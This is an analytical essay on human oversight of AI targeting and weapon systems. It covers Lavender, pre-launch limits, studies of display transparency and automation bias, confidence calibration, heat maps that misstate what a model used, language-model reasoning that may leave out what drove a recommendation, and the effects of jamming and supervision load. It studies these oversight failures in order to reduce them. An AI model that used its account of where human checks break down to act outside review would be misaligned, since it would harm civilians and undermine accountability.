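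Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is advisory software that labels people as suspected militants, not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers reviewing these people had little more than the label to go on. They often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources put the software's error rate at about 10%. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake but couldn't distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter.

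Abraham's account rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed it in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Without the review records, outsiders can't establish how long officers usually spent on a review or what else they consulted. If the officers described the practice accurately, a military can keep an approval step after dropping most of the checking. Their account doesn't establish how common this is, or whether the same officers would have caught more errors with more evidence and time.

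People may not be able to oversee data fusion in practice. Davidovic thinks that real-time human oversight of a fusion agent is impossible, because the agent makes too many decisions over too much data. Another AI tool could monitor the agent, but that tool would also have to interpret what it found. She therefore recommends measures that the operator does not carry out during an attack: more demanding tests, firm guardrails, and keeping parts of the agent's control software outside the language model's control.

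Her argument is weaker for simpler weapons. She accepts that human engagement can reduce the risks from object recognition on one-way attack drones, and the munition is one of these. An operator can check one of its labels against the underlying picture and signal in a few seconds. Older systems can also misidentify targets, as Patriot missile batteries did when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003. For simpler weapons, the sensible response is to show the evidence for the label earlier, at the moment of selection, when the operator is already looking.

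### Setting the limits before launch

People have more time before launch than at any later point. The Dutch "wider loop" approach relies on this. Commanders control the weapon when they plan the attack, and the weapon then works within their plan.

Türkiye took a related position in September 2026, when it agreed to join consensus on the UN experts' non-binding text. According to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegate said the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, which are milder than searching for targets, and it did not claim that such parameters are always enough.

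Wood (2026) also doubts that explainable AI is of much use to soldiers in the field, but he goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, provided that people set suitable targets and limits beforehand and act in good faith. He compares these weapons to an office thermostat that adjusts the heating to its owner's clothing. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat the whole time but forgot to allow for the visitor.

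Wood's reasoning is more useful for assigning responsibility than for preventing harm. If the munition hits a bus that drove into the area after launch, his reasoning may help to identify who should answer for it, but it wouldn't have helped anyone save the passengers. Unlike the owner in his thermostat example, who could have known about the visitor, the commander couldn't have known about the bus.

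Set-up can still greatly reduce errors, as the earlier calculation shows. If the commander can shrink the search area so that it still contains all 20 targets but only 98 other objects instead of 980, the same software produces about 5 false flags instead of 49. The share of flags that are right rises from 28% to almost 80% before review, and the same reviewer as before raises it to about 95%. But the commander has to know roughly where the targets are, and a commander who sends out a searching weapon may not know that.

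Commanders can also limit the types of target to remove a judgement that the weapon would make badly. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so even a perfect image classifier couldn't detect when it had stopped being a lawful target. A commander can avoid this problem by leaving buses off the target list.

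According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, operators may have less control than designers or commanders, and the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute attempt to intervene. The article still describes operators as the final safeguard, though not the only one.

Planning works best when the target is already known. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that the Dutch approach may have some use against targets that planners know exist and can map with reasonable certainty, such as a bridge. They think it is largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which nobody has located when the attack begins. A loitering weapon adds a further problem, because the conditions that justified its launch may change while it circles. Where civilians are present, they argue, the state would still owe them a duty of care but would have given up the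 means to influence what happens to them.

A serious set-up stage would involve a lot of work, as the ICRC's legal analysis shows. According to the ICRC, commanders must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints. A commander could perhaps do it for a short search over empty desert, but the list of possible strikes would be very long for a 5 km square with a village and 40 lorries.

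Armed forces have seldom relied on set-up alone. The ICRC reports that they use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, and that operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) similarly recommends combining limits on what the weapon may do, control over where it is used, and a person who can supervise and intervene. This is sensible because each part covers different errors. An operator can't spot a mislabelled lorry from a map of the permitted area, or tell from a good picture of the lorry that the whole area is in the wrong place.

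### Why the answer depends on the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one formula. A rule loose enough for a ship's defensive gun would permit too much in a city, they argue, while a rule strict enough for the city would ban defensive systems whose legality nobody has seriously disputed. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

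- A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
- A program selects and attacks in line with goals from the planning stage, with no further human involvement.

The default rule would require a person to select the target, with or without a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Human approval of the program's choice could be enough when planners have already located the target, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. For purely defensive systems such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, it could be enough for a person to supervise the system and be able to abort. The case for the default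 would be stronger for weapons that loiter, use machine learning or operate in swarms.

These rules would exclude the munition in the example because it loiters and attacks without needing approval. Some armed forces would find that too strict, especially over empty desert, but Onnasch and colleagues' finding about people who make the choice themselves gives some support to the distinction between choosing and approving.

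The scale measures who selects the target, however, and barely covers who decided what the target was. An operator who picks from a list ranks above one who approves a single suggestion, but neither will find evidence that would clear a target if an agent left it off both screens. Amoroso and Tamburrini address part of this problem separately, by requiring designers to give operators access to the weapon's sources of information and an account of its reasons.

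The tests give different priorities for different systems. The ship's gun leaves no time to check individual targets, so set-up matters most. With advisory software, a human already makes the final choice, and a second signature would achieve little if the second person saw the same label. The money would be better spent on the evidence for each identification. The munition over farmland needs tight limits before launch and an operator who can see, when it proposes an attack, why it has classified something as a radar. Detection is a lower priority for her because she can rarely notice what the munition has missed, so most of the protection at that stage has to come from better sensors and repeated passes.

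The stage that matters most for oversight can depend on where a weapon is used, even when the weapon stays the same. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for and strike targets by itself, inside an area its operator had designated. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its existing missiles so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

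## Do operators catch more errors when they are shown more?

Showing the operator the evidence for a label helps only if she then rejects more of the wrong labels. Researchers have been testing this for about ten years, mostly with students who supervise simulated drones and robot vehicles. Typically, a program recommends a plan, the participant accepts or rejects it, and the researchers vary how much of the program's reasoning appears on the screen. They call that amount "transparency", and many base their displays on Chen and colleagues' three-level model.

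A fuller display might change how often people accept correct advice, how often they reject wrong advice, how long they take and how hard the work feels. Researchers often combine the first two into one accuracy score, which is a poor guide for a weapon because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the munition's operator rejects a genuine radar, her side loses a target and perhaps an aircraft later, whereas accepting a false one kills the people in the lorry. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report.

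### Reasons and stated doubts

The most encouraging results come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program offered two plans and marked one as its top recommendation. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight.

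At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The highest level also listed uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports that participants accepted about 76% of correct recommendations at the lowest level, 87% at the middle level and 89% at the highest. They rejected about 55%, 67% and 81% of the wrong ones. Response time and workload did not change.

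The stated doubts made little difference to how people treated good advice, but they cut the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 33% to 19%.

However, these errors were easier to catch than a false label would be. The program went wrong because it lacked information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The screen also showed the program's reasons accurately even when its recommendation was wrong, so participants could compare those reasons with the true information they had and notice what the program had missed. The munition's operator may not receive a message that the "radar" is a lorry. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations per level, so one lucky guess raised their score by 33 points.

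In Wright and colleagues' 2016 convoy experiment, described earlier, participants also had to answer messages and watch for threats. Bhaskara reports that they accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw a reason for a change of route. Adding the time of the report removed most of that advantage, and what remained was not significant. The amount of information made no difference to how often participants rejected correct advice, how long they took or how much workload they reported.

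Bhaskara suggests that too much information may make people complacent, meaning that they stop checking. But one extra line adds little information, and the ambiguity of the time seems a better explanation.

In the same experiment, the display that gave a single reason led to the fewest wrong acceptances, but participants rated it the least usable of the three and trusted it less than the most detailed one. An army that chose between these displays by asking operators which they preferred would probably have picked one that led to more wrong acceptances.

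### More accurate, but no better at catching errors

Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and their colleagues have run a series of experiments with the same task, partly in consultation with the Australian military. For *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft recruited 131 undergraduates. On each mission, the students had up to 25 seconds to decide which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, while allowing for conditions such as rain along the route.

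A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Every student did 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one, which used bar graphs to show the Recommender's calculation and the conditions it had taken into account.

With the full display, students accepted 91% of correct advice instead of 86%, but they rejected about the same share of wrong advice, 73% instead of 72%. Correct decisions took about 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and average workload fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale. The Recommender was wrong 25 times in each set of 100 missions, and students accepted about seven of those errors with either display.

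Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing choices like these, explains how people can become more accurate without catching more errors. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells right advice from wrong, from bias, which is how inclined she is to agree whatever the advice. Let H be the share of correct advice she accepts and F the share of wrong advice she accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then:

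d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The full display raised the students' average d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, from 1.81 to 2.15. It also moved average c from −0.25 to −0.39, and a more negative c means that they agreed more readily. For wrong advice, the two changes roughly cancelled out. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that the students would have rejected about 77% of wrong advice if their readiness to agree had stayed the same.

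In practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, almost the same as their overall accuracy with the Recommender and the sparse display. With the full display, their accuracy rose to between 86% and 87%. The comparison is loose because they were still learning the task during practice, but it suggests that advice without reasons mostly made them faster.

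Other experiments have had worse results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from correct advice. Two earlier studies from Tatasciore's group also found that people with fuller displays were more inclined to agree with the advice.

### Telling people how sure the machine is

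About half of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each piece of advice. The researchers told them that these terms meant 90% and 60%, and the Recommender was right at those rates. On average, the students who saw the confidence levels did no better than the others on any measure.

Participants did use the confidence labels. They rejected 74% of the Recommender's wrong advice when it was labeled "somewhat" confident, but only 64% when it was labeled "highly" confident. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice when the label was "highly" confident. The labels changed how suspicious participants were of all the advice, right or wrong, but didn't help them pick out the errors.

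With a weapon, the danger is that operators will scrutinize the network's most confident mistakes the least. If a munition's network mislabels a snow-covered lorry with a confidence score of 0.97, the high score will discourage the operator from checking the label closely.

Confidence information has worked better elsewhere. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who also saw an updated display of the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the system was right just 25% of the time when its confidence was low. A pilot could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so, so they also rejected the advice that was right. Bartlett and McCarley tried numerical ratings, odds and percentages in a simpler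 task, where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and none of these formats helped.

A program's general reliability has a similar effect to confidence. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2024) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program was. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable version. They accepted more of the wrong advice from the more reliable version, even with the fuller display. The researchers think participants may not have examined the extra information closely because they expected the advice to be right.

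### Which improvements are reliable?

The table compares fuller displays with sparser ones in the experiments that separate the outcomes most clearly.

| Experiment | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better (76% to 89%) | Better (55% to 81%) | No change | No change |
| Wright and colleagues | No change | Better with a reason; most of the gain lost when the time of the report was added | No change | No change |
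| Gegoff and colleagues | Better with the less reliable program | Better only with the less reliable program | Faster | Lower |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Better (86% to 91%) | No change (72% and 73%) | About a second faster | Slightly lower |

People usually accept more of the correct advice when they are shown more. They seldom take longer to decide and sometimes decide faster, and in these tasks their workload stays level or falls a little. Of the four outcomes, rejecting wrong advice improves least reliably, though it matters most for an operator whose job is to stop bad attacks.

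Reviews can suggest a greater benefit than this. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite three, including the systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), for the view that transparency can improve accuracy without requiring more time or effort. That may well be true of overall accuracy, but in an experiment where three-quarters of the advice is correct, overall accuracy can rise entirely because people accept more of the advice.

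*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which a fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When the researchers pooled their work on the vehicle task, fuller displays improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and raised trust. The pooled result is stronger evidence than any one of the experiments, but it comes from one research group and one kind of task.

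### Why more information can fail

Extra information takes attention. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recordings of simulated drone searches to 26 students in a drone software course. When several drones changed their behaviour at the same time, each with its own explanation on the screen, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of the events. Each explanation may have been clear on its own, but people supervising a group of drones have to follow several at once.

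Showing operators more can also make them slower or worsen their performance. In an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues (2015), people with more information spent longer at each checkpoint, and adding predictions to the reasons increased fuel use. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) paused a simulation to ask people about the Autonomous Squad Member, the supply robot. Showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of the robot's reasoning and plans, but the advantage was no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty, using semi-opaque blocks and shaded areas. Participants may have found these symbols harder to read than a plain sentence about fog.

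Researchers disagree about how often explanations add to workload. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, cite studies in which transparency reduced it, studies in which it increased it, and others that found little effect. They treat the choice of explanation as a trade-off and write it as an optimisation problem, in which the designer looks for the explanation Z that maximises:

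I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) measures how much the explanation Z conveys about Y, what the person needs to know. I(X;Z) measures how much of the raw detail X the explanation carries. Both are in bits, and β sets how heavily the designer penalises detail. For the munition, a list of 200 image features would score badly, but "matches by shape only, no radar signal" would score well because those few words carry most of what the operator needs in order to doubt the label.

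Sanneman and colleagues tested the idea with explanations of a program's goals, which is a different problem from explaining a label. As they expected, more complex explanations went with higher workload. Understanding depended on how much relevant information the explanation preserved, but on one measure this was true only in a navigation task and not in a task with more complicated pictures. The way a designer draws an explanation therefore matters as well as how much it contains.

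An explanation can also persuade people whether or not it is sound. A neat bar graph makes a recommendation look carefully worked out, which may be why the students in the 2024 experiment agreed more often when they saw one. Their trust rose too. Higher trust is good when the advice is good, but a designer who measures only trust can't tell whether the display has informed people or just reassured them.

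The most serious problem for weapons is an explanation that repeats the machine's mistake. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the reasons on the screen were always true. In the 2024 experiment, when the Recommender overlooked a patch of rain, its graph also omitted the rain symbol and showed the wrong scores. To catch the error, a student had to look back at the map and notice that the rain was missing from the graph. This difference may explain why people caught many more errors in the first experiment and no more in the second, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

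A false label on the munition's screen would often be an error of this second kind. If the network has mistaken a satellite dish for a radar antenna, an explanation that highlights the dish with the words "antenna detected" repeats the mistake.

### How far do the results apply to combat?

The students in the 2024 experiment had 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions, and the whole session took two hours. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. After every mission they learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. Such feedback helps people discover when to distrust a machine, but a weapon's operator may never find out whether a target was correctly identified.

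Mistakes in the laboratory also have minor consequences. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched buildings on the advice of a robot that reported whether gunmen were inside. A participant who went in wearing light armour and met gunmen lost 20 seconds. No experiment of this kind reproduces fear, or the pressure on an operator who thinks that rejecting a real threat will get her own soldiers killed. That pressure would probably make her more likely to accept the machine's advice.

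Results from experienced people are more reassuring. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say that studies with experts have generally found better performance with transparency. These studies cover nuclear power-plant control (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), ship navigation, soldiers' manoeuvres and the supervision of automated driving. The benefits are therefore probably not limited to students. But better performance in a control room doesn't show that experts reject more false labels, and power-plant operators have many separate instruments for checking a suspicious reading. Most of the wider evidence also comes from laboratories, according to a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, cited by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*.

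Results from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) suggest that a short introductory course on AI could leave operators more trusting of an AI aid than no course at all. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national-security setting, and some participants had help from an AI aid. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the aid's help, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study surveyed the public, not soldiers, and did not test how much of the aid's reasoning people should see.

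The programs in these experiments were wrong 25% to 38% of the time, and critics could say that no army would buy such a weapon. Researchers use high error rates because they need many errors to compare displays. If people catch 72% of errors with one display and 82% with another, researchers need roughly 275 wrong recommendations per display to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With a program that was wrong once in 100 times, they would need about 27,500 trials per display.

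High error rates in the laboratory probably make the results too optimistic for a very reliable weapon, because people who meet an error every few minutes keep looking for the next one. Gegoff and colleagues' finding is consistent with this. The crew of a ship's gun, by contrast, may never have seen it pick out the wrong object. But the laboratory rates are not high compared with that of the munition over farmland, since more than half of the objects it identified as radars in the earlier example were lorries.

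The experiments also resemble semi-autonomous weapons more closely than supervised ones. Nothing happened until the participant chose a plan, and in the 2024 experiment running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The supervised munition attacks if its operator does nothing, so she can accept a false label by being slow or looking elsewhere. The students took about 11 seconds per decision, which would fit within the operator's 37 seconds, but they faced only one decision at a time and had no other job.

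### What the evidence favours showing

Specific doubts seem more useful than a general score. The line about fog showed people which part of the plan to question, whereas "somewhat confident" did not. No experiment here compares the two directly, but given the better result for specific doubts, the munition's display could reasonably show "camera only, no radar signal" more prominently than "0.87".

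The image behind a label should stay on the screen even when the software's confidence is high. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their display to show the video frames behind a drone's decision next to its explanation, so that people can check the decision without searching the screen. This would help with mistakes like one in their recordings, in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. But their design shows the detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence is low, to reduce clutter. That is sensible for a search and rescue team monitoring many drones, but in a weapon it would hide the evidence for high-confidence mistakes, which people already check least.

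Designers also cannot rely on operators to ask for the evidence. When Tatasciore and colleagues let people switch to the fuller display, they did so on 41% of missions. They switched more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were raised, and having the option did not improve their accuracy. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* describes a 2025 experiment in which participants whose trust was out of line with the advice were told to take their time and check the display carefully. These instructions did not make them more accurate, but a fuller display did.

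Akash and colleagues propose software that adjusts how much information a person sees according to estimates of her trust and workload. It estimates trust from whether she agrees with its advice, and workload from how long she takes to respond. In their tests, person and machine together performed better with this software than with a fixed display. Using this method for abort decisions would be risky, because the software couldn't distinguish an operator who agrees quickly after seeing a clear picture of a radar from one who has stopped looking.

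The display should probably always show disagreement between sensors, although none of these experiments tested this. It should also show what evidence is missing. In the 2024 task, what the Recommender had overlooked appeared only as a gap in a graph. A line reading "rain on route: not counted" would have been much easier to spot, but something other than the Recommender would have had to generate it. The munition's display would likewise list every sensor, including those that found nothing.

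Before buying a display that shows operators more, an army could test it by giving trained operators a realistic workload and a set of false labels, some with explanations that contain the same mistake. It should compare displays by the share of false labels that operators stop before the last abort point, and count separately the genuine targets they let through.

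## What makes some stages hard to show?

Set-up is easy to show, because people entered the limits and the munition only has to display them. Showing why the munition labelled a television van "air-defence radar" is much harder, because the engineers who built the software may not know either. At other stages the information exists, but jamming cuts the link, the operator has no time to read, or the army doesn't want to transmit it. These problems need different remedies. A better screen doesn't help an operator whose link is down, and even with a better link she may receive a label that nobody can explain.

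### What happens inside the network

A neural network turns an image into a label by arithmetic. The image enters as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, combines the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled images until the scores are mostly right.

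Engineers call the numbers in the network's middle layers features, and they have no agreed meaning. One feature may be high for rooftop dishes, for certain shadows and for the corner of a barn. The network's response to a dish may also involve hundreds of features. An engineer could print every number that led to "radar, 0.87" and still not know what the network had responded to.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could in theory understand it, but it is too large or changes too often for anyone to do so. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it even with unlimited time. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, while some very small models may be transparent.

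A rule-based classifier's decisions are easier to show because people wrote the rules it applies. For a radar lorry, the rules might require a length of 8 to 12 metres, a raised antenna and a signal on one of the stored radar frequencies. If the software applied them to the television van, the screen could list "length: yes; antenna: yes; signal: no", and the operator would know which test the van had failed.

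Rules have drawbacks too. If a rule depends on whether the vehicle has a raised antenna, and a neural network determines that from the image, its answer is as hard to explain as the original label. Puscas also notes that models with easily explained results are far less powerful than opaque ones. A designer can still use each where it works best, such as a network for the camera and a plain list of frequencies for the radio receiver. The operator could then check at least half of the evidence.

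### What a confidence score is worth

Scores that look like probabilities, such as the 0.87 beside the van, usually come from a formula called softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each label's raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores add up to one. Raw scores of 3.9 for "radar" and 2.0 for "lorry" become 0.87 and 0.13. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the network is right.

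A score that does match is calibrated. Suppose the munition gives 100 objects a score of 0.9. If 90 of them are radars, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and the screen looks exactly the same. Engineers often summarise these gaps as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average score_b|

Here b is a group of objects with similar scores, n_b is the number in that group and N is the total number of objects. If another 100 objects score 0.6 and 50 of their labels are right, that group's gap is 10 points. The error for all 200 is then ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10, or 0.20.

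Raw scores are often too extreme. In the 2025 paper, a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to zero and one, and a correction moved them towards the middle. But a correction is fitted to data from particular conditions, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, reports that calibration often fails when conditions change. Scores can become too high or too low, and the errors can differ between types of object. Recalibrating is difficult without labelled images from the new conditions, and an army is unlikely to have such images of enemy territory under fresh snow.

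A score's reliability depends on the mix of objects as well as the weather. Suppose that in trials with equal numbers of radars and lorries, an object scoring 0.9 was a radar nine times in ten. Radars would have received that score nine times as often as lorries did. The operator's square has 20 lorries for every radar, so among objects scoring 0.9 she should expect about nine radars for every 20 lorries. An object with that score therefore has a 31% chance of being a radar, even if every image is as clear as in the trials.

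Puscas asks what an operator should make of the remaining 13% when a screen shows an 87% probability. If the score is calibrated, about 13 of every 100 objects with that score are something else, but the operator can't tell from the score whether a particular object is one of them. The software also scores only the objects it has found, so a radar that the munition misses in fog has no score for anyone to correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that erred mostly by missing objects on street scenes from outside its training data. In another experiment, recalibration improved the scores in foggy scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

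### Explanations that may not be true

A heat map colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the label most. On an image of the television van, it might colour the dish red. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it describes what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. People would look at the dish, so a red dish seems convincing whether or not the network used it.

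Engineers can test the map by blanking out the dish and running the network again. If the score drops from 0.87 to 0.20, the dish probably mattered. If it stays at 0.85, the network may have relied on something else, such as the muddy track that appeared in most of its training pictures of radars. Engineers can also keep only the dish, to see whether it is enough to produce the label. Neither test is conclusive, because an altered picture, such as a van with a grey square on its roof, is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

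The results of such tests are discouraging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews them as background to a study of breast scans. Some heat-map methods were insensitive to the network's weights, so their maps could not reliably show how it reached its output. When researchers removed the supposedly important parts of images and retrained the networks, several methods did little better than a random ranking. Invisibly small changes to an image could also alter the map.

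Choosing a better method is difficult because different tests give conflicting results. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some methods score well when researchers delete the most important parts of an image first and badly when they start with the least important. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used logic problems, where it is easier to establish which inputs determine the answer. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in some scenarios. None of these experiments involved weapons, but the results are a good reason not to accept a heat map just because it highlights something sensible.

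Other explanation displays, or "dashboards", use pie charts of probabilities, dialogue boxes or lists of reasons. LIME, a popular technique, makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. Puscas reports that LIME is sometimes unreliable and that most of the visual tools make sense only to machine-learning experts. She adds that even with a fully transparent system, people might hold the operator entirely responsible for any error, since nobody can hold the software accountable.

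A language model used in military planning can explain its recommendations in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may be incomplete. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to bring commanders better information faster, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such an agent may write out a chain of reasoning before it recommends, say, which of two bridges to strike. Planners can check the facts and logic in that text. But the model generates the text in the same way as its other output, and the text may omit something that affected the recommendation, such as the order in which reports arrived.

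### When the link fails

Operators in Ukraine often lose their view of an attack in its last seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by an American think tank, describes how a pilot flies a small drone by its video feed, confirms the target by eye and switches on a target lock. An onboard computer then follows the target and steers the drone, even if the link drops. Portable Russian jammers block signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 7 to 11 seconds to cover that distance, and the pilot may never know if a civilian walks up to the target during that time.

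Armies accept this because autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes, from around 10–20% to around 70–80% according to CSIS. These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic, but even a much smaller gain would appeal to a pilot chasing a moving vehicle, especially when the signal lags. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties pilots may face.

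A drone's own movements can also cut off the operator's view, as jamming can. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that the Hornet attack drone communicates through a satellite terminal and that a steep dive or sharp turn can make its antenna lose the satellite. The operator may therefore lose sight of the attack when the drone manoeuvres to begin it.

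The practice has spread quickly. During Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, according to a Ukrainian security service statement quoted by Janes. At about that time, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By August 2026, Zhluktenko described target lock as a feature of many Ukrainian drones, though he said people still had a significant role in all the systems then in use, especially in choosing targets.

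Most of this evidence therefore concerns semi-autonomous weapons that lose their link to the operator during engagement, after a person has identified the target. Losing the link earlier would be worse, because even a good display couldn't show anyone what the weapon had identified as its target before it struck. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), a Ukrainian expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. He warns that on a long flight without contact, a system error could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

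A weak link can also mislead the operator by delivering the munition's label for an object on time but the evidence for it too late. Suppose interference leaves the munition with 10 kilobits per second. The line "object 14, radar, 0.87" takes a fraction of a second to send, but a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds, slightly longer than the operator has to abort. A 5-kilobyte picture of the vehicle alone would take four seconds, so the designer should have the munition send that first and the rest of the scene later.

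### Too fast and too many

Even with a perfect link, the munition would produce information much faster than anyone could read it. If its camera takes ten images a second and each shows 20 objects, labeling them all produces 200 labels a second. Software has to select which labels reach the screen, and the operator can't check the ones it leaves out. Explanations take even longer to read than labels. At about four words a second, a typical reading speed, a 40-word explanation would use up 10 of her 37 seconds before she had looked at the target.

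The US military expects this pressure to increase. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to the Bloomberg report. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In very fast attacks, though, operators monitoring a system could be seeing its actions only after they have happened.

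One person may also have to supervise many weapons. A standard estimate of how many she can manage, known as fan-out, depends on two times. Crandall (2009) defines neglect time as how long a vehicle is expected to perform acceptably with no attention from its operator, and interaction time as how long she must spend on average to restore or maintain its performance. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the formula to Olsen and Goodrich:

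number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each munition can operate for 50 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, the formula gives 50/10 + 1, or six, as the number one operator can handle. She spends 10 seconds on each in turn and returns to the first after a minute, when it next needs attention. The formula doesn't account for the time she takes to remember which munition she is looking at, or for two munitions needing attention at once.

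Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added those delays to a simulation of drone supervision. The predicted number of drones one operator could supervise dropped by up to 67%, mainly because the operator lost time when she was no longer aware of the situation. It dropped by 36% even in a highly automated system in which she handled only exceptions. If the same reductions applied to the six munitions, the operator could manage about two of them at 67% and about four at 36%.

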